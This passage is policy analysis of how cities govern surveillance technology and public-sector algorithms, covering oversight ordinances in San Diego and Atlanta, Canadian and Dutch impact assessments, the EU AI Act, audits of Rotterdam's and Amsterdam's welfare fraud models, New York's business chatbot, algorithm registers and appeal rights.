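San Diego's council could act quickly because a local law already required it to review police technology every year. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) promotes a model law of this kind, called Community Control over Police Surveillance. Twenty-six places with nearly 18 million residents have adopted one, according to ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy* (2026). The details vary, but a full version has four steps:

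1. The city publishes an inventory of its surveillance technology.
2. Before a department acquires something new, it writes an impact report and a policy stating who may use the tool, for what, and how long the data is kept.
3. The council holds a public hearing and votes.
4. Each year, the department reports on how it used the tool, and the council decides whether to continue.

The third step has to cover gifts as well as purchases. Atlanta's police foundation has helped pay for surveillance equipment with private money, according to an opinion piece in the AJC (2026), the city's main newspaper, and the Los Angeles cameras cost the city nothing. A council that controls only spending would have no say over either. The City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026) called for rules requiring departments to get the council's approval before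 accepting grants or donations for surveillance outside the annual budget. The council passed the resulting ordinance 10–0 on April 23, 2026, according to the tracking site Y'ALL, City Hall (2026).

San Diego is the clearest example of such a law changing an outcome. But the council president moved the review forward from December because of news about the tracking of the officer and the victim, which the annual report had not exposed. The law ensured that members had a scheduled vote, while residents and reporters gave them the reason to act. At the same meeting, the council renewed dozens of other police technologies, which members can hardly have examined as closely. The law had also failed to stop the readers in 2023, when the council approved them against the advice of its privacy board.

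Critics say that many of these laws lack enforcement. If a department buys a tool without approval or ignores its policy, the council can complain but may be reluctant to cut the police budget. The ACLU's model bill strengthens enforcement by requiring cities to delete data that police collect in breach of the rules and by restricting its use in court. Officers then have a practical reason to follow the policy, because an unauthorised search could spoil a prosecution. The opposing argument is that a guilty person may then go free because someone filed the wrong form, which harms crime victims. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the data but let judges admit evidence after minor mistakes.

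### Atlanta's three levels

Atlanta's council passed ordinance 26-O-1401 by a vote of 14–0 on December 7, 2026, according to *Atlanta approves three-tier review for police facial recognition* (DiRienzo, 2026). The ordinance requires a public inventory, regular audits and annual reports. It bans discriminatory use and creates an oversight panel of council members, community representatives and a technical expert chosen by the ACLU.

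The ordinance sorts technology into three levels. The lowest includes dashboard cameras, the second includes plate readers and gunshot detection, and the third includes facial recognition and AI that profiles, predicts or ranks individuals. The ACLU of Georgia compared the city's version with its own model ordinance a few days before the vote.

| | Atlanta's ordinance | ACLU model |
|---|---|---|
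| Council approval and public hearing | Third level only | All contracts and donations above $20,000 |
| Impact report and use policy | Second and third levels | All technology |
| Data collected in breach of the rules | No duty to delete | Must be deleted, with limits on use in court |
| Reports and audit findings | Available through records requests | Posted on a public web page |

The comparison comes from a group that wanted a stronger law, and the council may have changed some details before it voted. If the first row still holds, the police can add plate readers without the hearing that a facial recognition system would need, even though Atlantans came to City Hall because of plate readers. The group's summary doesn't mention forecasts about places at any level, so software that picks streets to patrol could be exempt from the strictest review, much as it is from the EU's ban.

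Sorting tools by risk is sensible, because a council that has to debate every replacement dashboard camera will have less time for facial recognition. San Diego required a vote on everything and ended up approving renewals in bulk. But the level should depend on what a tool can reveal about people. A network that can reconstruct months of someone's journeys is more like persistent location tracking, which Atlanta puts in the third level, than like new cameras outside a public building.

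Mayor Andre Dickens says the ordinance will protect privacy and keep the city safe. Devin Franklin of the Southern Center for Human Rights replied that "half measures are not protection". The ACLU of Georgia (2026) called the vote a missed opportunity, though it welcomed the council's intention to keep working on the issue. The ACLU's main demand had been for residents to have more say before the city adopts a technology. The new panel includes community representatives, but it will meet that demand only if they see proposals before the police sign a contract.

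## Assessing the impact before launch

An impact assessment is a structured examination of whom a system may harm and how the city will prevent that harm, done before the system launches. The impact reports that surveillance laws require are one example. Some governments now require an assessment even for software that sorts benefit claims, but the department that wants the system usually writes it.

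### From description to decision

A city that owns 20,000 flats might consider software that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency. The assessment should start with the decision the software affects, which is which tenants wait for repairs, and with the other ways the city could make that decision. The city could handle requests in order of arrival, give phone staff a short checklist, or spend the licence fee on another plumber. If the assessment leaves out the option of not using software, it can only compare versions of the software.

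The next step is to list who gains and who may be harmed. Tenants with dangerous faults should gain. A tenant with damp walls may lose, because damp is rarely the most urgent problem and newer cases can keep overtaking it. Someone with limited English might report a gas leak as "bad air" and end up far down the queue.

The city then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Say tenants report 200 dangerous faults a year, 20 of them from households with limited English. Staff now miss 16 of the 200, including 2 from those households. In tests, the software misses 10, including 5 from those households. Using it would reduce missed faults overall but raise the chance of missing one reported by a household with limited English from 10% to 25%. These counts also don't reflect severity, though a missed gas leak can kill a family and a missed broken handrail usually won't.

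Safeguards should match these harms. An employee could read every request that mentions a smell, smoke or lost heating, and a maximum wait would protect the tenant with damp. A promise that staff will review the list is weaker, because someone who checks only the top 50 requests won't see a leak ranked 3,000th.

The city should consult tenants while it can still drop the idea, and publish the assessment along with the options it rejected. Finally, an official other than the one who proposed the system should approve it, send it back for changes or refuse it.

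### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government assesses impact with a scored questionnaire. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. About 97 federal institutions have to use it, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Cities don't have to, but they can, because the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is open source.

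The rules apply to any software, not only AI, that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's rights or interests, even if it only gives an officer a score. Software that just applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age, is exempt. Pilots that affect real people also need an assessment, so Amsterdam's live test of Smart Check would have needed one.

A department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, and publishes the second version. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored determines the level. The point ranges below assume rounding to whole percentages.

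| Level | Score | Points | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | 0–43 | No peer review |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 | Peer review |
| III, high | 51–75% | 86–127 | Peer review, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | 128–169 | As Level III, with stricter peer review and Treasury Board approval |

At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions.

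The answers about safeguards are worth up to 77 points. A department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more), and otherwise deducts nothing.

### Scoring the repair tool

The table shows invented but plausible scores for the repair tool in each area, assuming that staff choose each day's jobs from the ranked list. The maximum scores come from the current form.

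| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Repair tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients | 22 | 7 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 17 | 4 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its output, whether it keeps learning | 15 | 5 |
| Decision | Type of decision | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | Rights, health, money, how long effects last | 52 | 12 |
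| Data | Personal information, sources, security | 55 | 13 |
| Total | | 169 | 42 |

With 42 points, or 24.9%, the repair tool is just inside Level I. An earlier version of the form, which the Government of Canada used for an Employment Insurance tool, added three points for replacing a human decision. If the current version does the same, and the city lets the software send out crews by itself, the score rises to 45 points, or 26.6%, which is Level II and requires a peer review.

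The city could return to Level I without giving the decision back to staff. If the city gets 62 points for its safeguards, the score falls by 15% to 38.25, or 22.6%. The city would then avoid an outside review because it had reported good safeguards, although a reviewer might have found that they didn't work.

Consultation has little effect on the result. It accounts for ten of the 77 safeguard points, and a department can earn the full deduction from the other 67 without consulting anyone. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. A city that never checks how the tool treats tenants with limited English could therefore score lower than one that checks and finds a problem. Giving unknown answers the highest score until someone investigates would be safer.

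The form adds up risks much as the sum rule adds up benefits, so a system that could cause severe harm can still get a low total. The worst possible answers to every question about impact would add up to only 52 points, or 31%, which would put the system at Level II if everything else scored zero. No real system would have this combination of answers, but a city adapting the form could add a rule that any serious risk of death or homelessness puts a system at Level III or above.

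A score still has advantages. It gives the department less discretion over safeguards, and residents can dispute a particular answer. A tenant who reads that delays are "brief" can reply that the last one took five months.

### The Dutch assessment

Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the Interior Ministry, which published it in 2021. Lawyers, data scientists, managers and the staff who will use the system work through its questions together and write down their answers, but the assessment doesn't produce a score. The questions cover why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and method it uses, and how staff will act on the output.

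The last part is about fundamental rights, and has seven steps:

1. Identify which rights the algorithm affects.
2. Check whether specific laws already protect them.
3. Judge how seriously it interferes with each right.
4. State the objectives that might justify this.
5. Ask whether the algorithm would achieve them.
6. Look for a less intrusive way to do so.
7. Decide whether the benefits justify the interference that remains.

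If the repair tool used tenants' health records to find people whom damp could make ill, it would interfere with the tenants' privacy for a good purpose, and it might work. The sixth step would probably rule out using the records, because the city could instead ask tenants who report damp whether anyone at home has asthma. On a scored form, the health records would add a few points and the project could still go ahead.

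Amsterdam's Participation Council raised the issue in the seventh step when it called Smart Check disproportionate. Unlike a bias test, the Dutch method lets a team weigh that objection seriously. But a team that wants its system can convince itself that the benefits justify it, and no score would then trigger an outside review. In 2022 the lower house of parliament asked the government to make the assessment compulsory for algorithms used to judge people or make decisions about them.

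### What the EU will require

The AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment for many systems in areas such as benefits, education, employment and policing. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty falls on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. They must describe:

- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
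- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

The list doesn't require a city to compare using the system with doing without it, or to consult the people affected. In similar cases, a city may also rely on an earlier assessment or on the vendor's own. A vendor could assess its repair tool once and offer the result to ten cities, although the risks in a city where many tenants have limited English differ from those in a city where few do.

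The duty was to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply, unless the design changes significantly. A city that launches a benefits model in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years before the rules apply to it. The regulation also lets cities reuse parts of the privacy assessments they already write, which should save small councils some work.

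Many city systems will never need this assessment. The law firm Freshfields explains that safety components in road traffic are exempt from it. Under the 2026 law, software used only to improve performance or efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A signal controller that makes pedestrians wait longer so that cars can move faster might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules altogether.

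It is unclear whether the repair tool would be covered. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public services, but ranking people already entitled to repairs may not count. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96*, a copy of the law's explanatory text, lists housing among the public services that private organisations may provide. A housing association could therefore have the same duty as a city if the tool counts as high-risk.

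A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. If the tool's use is on the list, it would therefore count as high-risk if it predicted which tenants will fall ill, but might not if it only sorted requests by type of fault.

### What completed assessments show

Canada's published forms are the easiest to study. The Open Government Portal includes assessments of software for veterans' disability and mental health benefits. One set of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers an Employment Insurance workload tool that prioritizes active claims. The tool scored 30 points for risk and 29 for safeguards. This put it at Level I, which requires neither peer review nor notice to claimants.

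A low score may be reasonable for a tool that doesn't refuse anyone. But moving one claim up a queue moves another down, and someone waiting for unemployment benefits can fall behind on rent. A low score is least convincing for systems like this one and the repair tool, because each delay looks minor and reversible on a form that doesn't count repeated delays to the same person.

The published forms are useful to outsiders. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer who uses them to understand algorithms that affect his clients' cases. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the government keeps revising its questions and scoring. The revisions are a good sign, but they mean that scores from different years aren't comparable.

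The forms are much less useful for learning whether assessments change anything. A department has to publish before launch, so a project it abandons during design may never appear. Even a large number of published forms would be weak evidence without a list of the systems that should have one. Since departments already complete the form twice, they could publish both versions. If the first listed a serious risk and the second described a new safeguard, residents would have some evidence that the assessment had worked. They could also question the purpose of the first form if its answers were identical to the second's.

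The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2025) interviewed people who build or use high-risk AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. It found that their assessments did not systematically consider risks to fundamental rights, and that safeguards were fragmented. The AI Act's duties did not yet apply, so organisations may do better once the law requires it. The agency recommends guidance with worked examples, and ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* now sets out a five-phase process for public authorities.

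### Approval in stages

An assessment written before launch can't cover what a city learns later. Two proposals from 2026 would have cities approve a system several times. Yigitcanlar and colleagues would require a project to meet set criteria before it moves to the next stage. Human x AI Europe's *Governing Urban AI from the Frontline* (2026) summarises their proposal and reduces it to three questions for every stage: who is responsible when the system fails, how staff will notice if it gets worse, and how the city will switch back.

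These are good questions for a city with three IT employees, and many cities probably couldn't answer them about software they already use. But a city could answer all three about a system that residents have good reason to reject. The summary acknowledges that the framework's plans for public participation are underdeveloped.

Mushkani gives residents a larger role in his proposal for a "Right to AI", which covers systems that represent or redesign public space. The proposal has five decision points, each with documents the city must produce and events that should pause the project.

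| Before the city may | It needs, for example | It should pause if |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system | A record of which values residents dispute | A single score replaces disputed values |
| Build or buy it | A plan for measuring errors and handling appeals | Residents have no way to challenge results |
| Run a pilot | An analysis of errors | Errors are unacceptable for some group or area |
| Continue or expand | A report on the pilot and a public notice | Complaints cluster, or use exceeds what was approved |
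| Renew it | A report on how performance has changed | Performance drifts, or staff break the rules |

A standing group of residents could recommend a pause, and a council committee would authorise major changes. The rule about exceeding approved use would have applied when San Diego's police began using the streetlight cameras. A project under staged approval also stops unless someone votes to continue it, unlike the Los Angeles camera trial.

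"Unacceptable" errors and "clusters" of complaints are left undefined, which is a weakness because cities need numerical thresholds. But these are easy to set badly. Suppose the repair city pauses its tool whenever it misses more than 10% of dangerous faults in households with limited English. With only 20 such faults a year, three misses would trigger a pause. Even if the tool's true error rate were 8%, the same as staff's overall rate, it would miss at least three in about one year out of five. The city could instead count misses over several years, or investigate after three and stop the tool only after a larger number.

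Neither proposal has been tested as a whole. Mushkani and his colleagues tried out ways to collect residents' judgements in Montréal, but not the decision points or the power to pause. He lists whether cities would use that power as a question for future research. Barcelona has gone further in practice. According to Human x AI Europe, it has internal rules for every stage from the call for bids to the algorithm's removal, though the rules alone don't show that the city has ever rejected a system.

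### When departments assess themselves

All three government instruments rely on people who usually want the project to succeed. Even if they are honest, they may see a delay as a mere inconvenience because they have never waited three weeks for heating. Residents typically see only the finished document, which doesn't show the options the department rejected or the doubts it resolved.

In the EU, a city has no duty to assess an AI system's effect on rights if the vendor decides that the system qualifies for the exemption for narrow tasks. FRA found that people sometimes classified the same system differently. One interviewee thought a system wasn't high-risk because it used no personal data, and another because safeguards had removed every risk, but neither is a test in the law. The original Act required vendors claiming the exemption to publish a short summary of their reasons. The 2026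 amendment dropped that requirement, but vendors must still write down their assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it.

There are good reasons to let a department write the first draft of its own impact assessment, but they don't justify letting it make the final decision on a system that can cause someone to lose their home. The department knows its own work best, and staff who have to think through the harms may design a better system. Sending every assessment to outsiders would also slow down harmless projects, and small cities may have nobody to send them to.

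Outside review is the most established remedy. Canada requires it from Level II upwards, but under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department that commissions the review selects the reviewers. A central office or the council's own auditor could choose them instead. EU public bodies will have to send their results to a national supervisory authority, but Article 27 doesn't require them to wait for the authority's approval. Equality and human rights bodies can obtain the documents through that authority, which may help them bring a case but won't necessarily stop a launch.

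A city could also pay the people affected to write their own assessment. Tenants would know, for instance, that many of their neighbours have given up on the repairs line, which tests on past requests can't show. At the rate Snohomish County paid its assembly members, paying 12 tenants for about 40 hours each would cost $6,000 in total, plus interpreters and expert help. If the tenants recommend refusing the system, the elected council should also have to vote on it, as it should have with Smart Check.

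These reviews would have more force if the city refused to sign a contract until it had approved the assessment. It could also require the vendor to allow independent tests. A city has more bargaining power before it signs, which matters because trade secrets can limit a buyer's ability to examine software, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat warns. But departments can get free tools and software updates without a purchase, so the rule should apply whenever a department first uses software to rank or judge residents.

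## Auditing, disclosure and appeal after launch

An impact assessment predicts how a system will affect people. Once the system is running, the city has to audit it to find out whether the prediction was right. The auditors should not have built the system, and they can audit it well only if the city has saved the right evidence from the first day.

### What to arrange before launch

Before a city switches a system on, it should:

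- keep a log of every case, including the model version, the data it used, its score, what staff did next and how the case ended
- handle some cases the old way, for comparison
- record outcomes for each group of residents, and check a random sample of people the system did not select
- get a contractual right for auditors to inspect the model, its code and its records, and to run their own tests
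- announce which result would stop the system, and who would have to stop it.

Cities need to keep logs because their models change. Rotterdam retrained its welfare model every year, so the journalists who tested the 2020–21 version could not tell how earlier versions had treated people. Because logs contain sensitive data, a city should delete them eventually, but not until after the next audit and the appeal deadline.

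Contract rights are useful only if the city enforces them. New York's technology office paid a vendor $2.5 million to help plan MyCity, an online portal for city services. The contracts required detailed plans and cost estimates. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked for these documents for months, and the office never produced evidence that the vendor had delivered them. A city could avoid this by withholding payment until it has the records an auditor will need.

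### The comparison Amsterdam lost

In its 2023 pilot, Amsterdam's welfare screening model, Smart Check, replaced the caseworkers' first check on every application. If caseworkers had kept judging some applications during the pilot, the city might have learned whether the model was more biased than they were. It would also have had a better idea of whether investigations increased because of the model or because different people were applying.

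The simplest solution would have been to send a random half of the 1,582 applications to caseworkers and the rest to the model. If caseworkers had flagged 7% of their half and the model 26% of its half, the city could have compared about 55 caseworker flags with 206 model flags. With so few caseworker flags, the city could have largely ruled out chance only if the shares of wrong flags differed by at least about 15 percentage points. The sample would have been large enough to detect a big improvement, but far too small to compare bias against particular groups.

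Alternatively, caseworkers could have judged every application without seeing the model's score. This would have given a more precise comparison because the caseworkers and the model would have judged the same people. But to learn which was right when they disagreed, the city would have had to investigate people whom only one had flagged, many of whom had done nothing wrong. It could have limited the harm by investigating only a random sample of these people.

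### Who should do the audit

The people who know a system best are often too close to it, while those with no stake in it struggle to see inside.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Full | Low, since it answers to the city's managers | Managers can ignore or skip its tests |
| Public audit office | Usually a legal right to documents and data | High | Can recommend changes but rarely order them |
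| Journalists and researchers | Whatever the city releases or a court orders | High | May wait years for access |

An internal team can at least follow an outside standard. The Netherlands' national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, wrote a framework for checking government algorithms. Its report *Algoritmes getoetst* tested nine algorithms against the framework and found that only three met all the basic requirements. Amsterdam used the same framework for Smart Check.

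Public audit offices usually offer the best balance of access and independence, as Chicago's inspector general showed by examining gunshot alerts. But they can examine only a few systems a year. Journalists can ask questions that no official wants to raise, but according to the Pulitzer Center, most investigations look only at a system's results because algorithms are hard to obtain under public records laws.

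### Letting outsiders design the tests

Amsterdam let journalists test Smart Check without giving them applicants' files. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the system's code, documents and data in January 2023. The city quickly released the code and documents, but data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records. The journalists therefore designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back only totals.

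The totals showed how many people the model had flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, missed, or correctly left unflagged. The city broke them down by eight characteristics, such as gender, citizenship and parenthood. It did this for the training and test data, the trial on past applications and the live pilot, and for the model before and after its correction for bias.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that this arrangement could become a template, and it is a large improvement on refusing access. But the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. Although they saw no sign of tampering, the city could not fully reproduce its own results when it repeated parts of its analysis. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test cases, and some figures for the corrected model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

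Totals can also hide what happens to people who belong to two groups. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50 women and 50 men, and 50 of those 100 people are citizens and 50 are non-citizens. Non-citizen women could account for none of the wrong flags or half of them, and the totals would be the same. Outsiders can request a figure for the combined group, but only if they think to ask for it, and a figure for a very small group could make individuals identifiable.

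A city could make this arrangement more trustworthy by saving a fixed copy of the data and code before the audit and having its public audit office run the tests. The journalists would still see only totals, but they would no longer depend on the department they were checking.

### What auditors found in Rotterdam

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to estimate how likely each of them was to have broken the rules, whether deliberately or by mistake. The model used 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, the city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average. Some only had to provide documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

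Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the city's algorithms in 2021. Its *gekleurde technologie* reports that the city had no complete list of them, that nobody had overall responsibility, and that the city did not evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. Residents called in for a check could not properly see what part the welfare model had played. The auditors also warned that a variable for low literacy could stand in for a group the model was not supposed to single out. The city accepted all six recommendations.

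The lack of evaluation is striking because Rotterdam, unlike Amsterdam, still had other methods to compare with. Until 2021, it also chose people for investigation at random and through themed checks, for example on young men in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports obtained internal documents showing that the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding violations. In the random sample, about 21% of people had broken a rule. If "50% better" means that this share rose by half, about 32% of the people the model selected had broken a rule, and the other 68% were investigated without having broken one.

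### What journalists found inside the model

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting what it needed from Rotterdam. The city released the source code and the list of variables after a public records request, and later, facing possible court action, the model itself. It refused to share the training data, but it sent charts of each variable in a web file whose code contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city later said this "should not have happened". Rotterdam was still the only one of dozens of cities contacted to give the journalists this much access. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

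With the model and the records, the journalists could alter one fact about everyone and see how the scores changed. For example, they made two copies of the data, one listing everyone as a woman and the other listing everyone as a man, and counted how many people in each copy scored above a high-risk threshold. The threshold was the score that 10% of people exceeded in the original data.

Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed the threshold, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. These differences add up. When the journalists changed everyone's data to describe a migrant mother with several disadvantages, people were more than five times as likely to exceed the threshold as when the data described a single Dutch man.

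This method also separates the effect of a characteristic from the effects of others that tend to accompany it. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. But when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, only about 11% of people exceeded the threshold. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts about parents' lives, such as having been in a relationship. Deleting the question about children would hardly have changed how often the model selected parents.

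Some of the model's patterns were based on very little evidence. Age affected the score more than anything else, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880.

Because the journalists never received the results of past investigations, they could show that the model selected more women, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. In Amsterdam, they knew how often the model was wrong about each group but couldn't examine individual records. An auditor needs both the investigation results and the individual records to find out whether a system makes unfair mistakes and why.

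Rotterdam's staff could have found much of this themselves. The city's code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

### What changed in Rotterdam

Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. The Rainforest Journalism Fund links this to the auditors' criticism, while the city says that in its own checks it found bias it could not remove, even after changing the variables four times. Both the criticism and the city's checks may have contributed. In July 2021, the city was planning to hire an algorithm expert and set up an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021).

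The city council later asked the auditors for a second report, which came out in 2024 and was much milder but still critical, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. The auditors called internal oversight weak and said the city had not yet kept its promise to involve residents in developing algorithms. Their main objection was that officials, rather than elected politicians, were deciding which ethical risks to accept. The responsible alderman then proposed a set of principles for the council to debate.

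The two audits led Rotterdam to end a harmful practice and its politicians to start discussing what to allow. But the model had been selecting people for about four years before the first audit, and three years after that audit the city still had not decided who should set the limits.

### Auditing a whole city's AI in New York

An audit can also cover how a city manages all its AI systems. New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, examined New York City's AI from January 2019 to November 2022, using a sample of agencies that included the police, schools, buildings and child welfare departments. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that he found the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework". Agencies had to report some kinds of AI each year, but no citywide rules governed how they used it.

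The city responded in October 2023 with an action plan, which has 37 actions according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025). In a follow-up published on August 27, 2026, DiNapoli's office found that the city had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and set up a steering committee. But according to Smart Cities Dive, it still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

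City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that risk assessments were optional for agencies and that residents had no formal way to raise concerns. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. The longer list is welcome, but because agencies report their own tools, nobody can tell how much of the growth comes from wider use and how much from better reporting.

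New laws required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. The office will evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and set up a process for complaints. In July City Hall said it had budgeted for six positions, but by late August it had announced nothing more about the office's work. Six people could not closely examine all 86 tools on the list every year, so they would do best to start with the ones that can make someone lose a home or a benefit.

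### New York's business chatbot

New York launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In early 2024, reporters found that it gave illegal advice. It told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, suggested that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

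The head of the small business department had said that the city must not "lose that kind of trust even one time", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Yet the city kept the chatbot online, adding warnings, improving some answers and limiting the questions it would take. In March 2025, the city expanded the chatbot to cover general city services.

The city comptroller's auditors tested the MyCity chatbot for their 2025 report on MyCity. When they asked the same question about business waste twice, it refused to answer the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. It gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered well when they wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors pointed out that this could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

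The technology office said the chatbot was at least 95% accurate. The auditors replied that the office had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of answers it had recorded, which was smaller than the number of questions people had asked. If people ask 1,000 questions and the office records 900 answers, 860 of them accurate, the office's method gives an accuracy of 96% and the auditors' method gives 86%. For August 2025, the auditors' method gave weekly figures of 85% to 93%. If the city had promised to switch the chatbot off when accuracy fell below 95%, the office and the auditors would have disagreed about whether the city had to do so.

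The auditors and the office also disagreed about users' opinions. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71% of ratings, while the office reported it as about 2% of all answers. The office's figure counts unrated answers as satisfactory. The auditors' figure may exaggerate the problem, since annoyed people are more likely to rate an answer. Neither figure includes mistakes that users didn't notice. For example, a shop owner who is wrongly told that refusing cash is legal may well rate the answer positively.

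A better test would be for staff who know the rules to check a random sample of answers. If they checked 200 and found 10% wrong, their estimate of the error rate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. The auditors recommended structured testing, but the technology office disagreed with that and their other six recommendations.

In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani, looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap, called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable". The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of his transition team had suggested the cut after seeing the news coverage. The reporting therefore had an effect, but only after nearly two years, when a new mayor needed to save money. A rule requiring the city to take the chatbot offline after a serious legal error would have protected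 people much sooner.

### Algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses, with a description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first in September 2020. Each register at first listed only a few systems and explained, for example, what data a system used and how staff supervised it. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen warned in 2021 that such registers could become "ethics theater", because publishing descriptions doesn't settle whether a city should use the systems at all.

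The Netherlands now has a national algorithm register, but it is far from complete. Gemeente.nu reported in autumn 2024 that about 90 municipalities, roughly a quarter of the total, had published algorithms in it. Rotterdam's own register listed 20 algorithms, while its auditors had identified more than 60 that might be risky. Entries from national bodies are also incomplete. The government said in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that during 2025 police would add a tool for predicting reoffending by young people.

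A register can also miss a discontinued method that is still in use under another name. The Netherlands phased out a fraud scorecard nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that several municipalities kept using other software with the same scoring formula. A register that lists only product names would not reveal this, so it should also describe how each system calculates a score.

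Even a detailed register entry can mislead. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the national register, correctly states that the model is out of use. But it still says that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do, which is what the city had hoped for. The entry does not give the pilot's results or explain why the city stopped the project, although the city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after stopping.

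Good figures on how many residents use these registers are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests that few of the people most affected use them. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's doctoral thesis on Rotterdam, cites research showing that benefit recipients often don't know that their municipality collects and uses their data. They have little reason to search a register for a system they have never heard of. Registers are probably more useful to journalists, lawyers and council members, who can act on residents' behalf. That is a good reason to publish test results, complaints and audit dates as well as descriptions of the systems.

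### Notice, reasons and human review

A city has to notify people directly when a system affects them. A letter calling someone in for a welfare check should say that a model selected them and link to the model's register entry. Mrs. Ceylan, a benefit recipient, went further at a Rotterdam council committee in December 2021, asking that residents be able to see every file, note and notification the city holds about them.

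The city should also give the main reasons for a selection, because these determine what a resident can dispute. If one reason is an outdated address, the resident can ask a caseworker to correct it. A resident selected for being 24, and correctly recorded as 24, has to argue that age should not count, and only someone with authority over the model can change how it uses age.

Someone who can change the result must then review the case. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a decision is based solely on automated processing. Cities often say this right doesn't apply because an employee makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in 2023. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A city can check whether its reviewers exercise judgement by occasionally giving them past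 cases with known mistakes and counting how many they catch.

People who have a right to appeal may not use it. None of the applicants in Amsterdam's pilot opted out of the scoring, and users rated only about 3% of the New York chatbot's answers. Kersing notes that benefit recipients often lack the knowledge and resources to challenge a decision. In the British welfare survey, a right of appeal did not significantly change people's attitudes to AI. A small number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system works well. To make appeals easier, a city could accept them by phone, pay for independent advice and suspend any cut in benefits until the review is over.

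### Repairing a fault for everyone

Individual appeals are a poor remedy for a fault that affects many people. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly cuts 600 people's benefits, and 5% of them appeal. Even if all 30 win, the other 570 still lose money. The people who appeal are also likely to have the most time, confidence and help.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used a faulty calculation to wrongly demand repayments from more than half a million benefit recipients, according to Kersing. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that the calculation did not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings, but it kept using the calculation against other people until late 2019.

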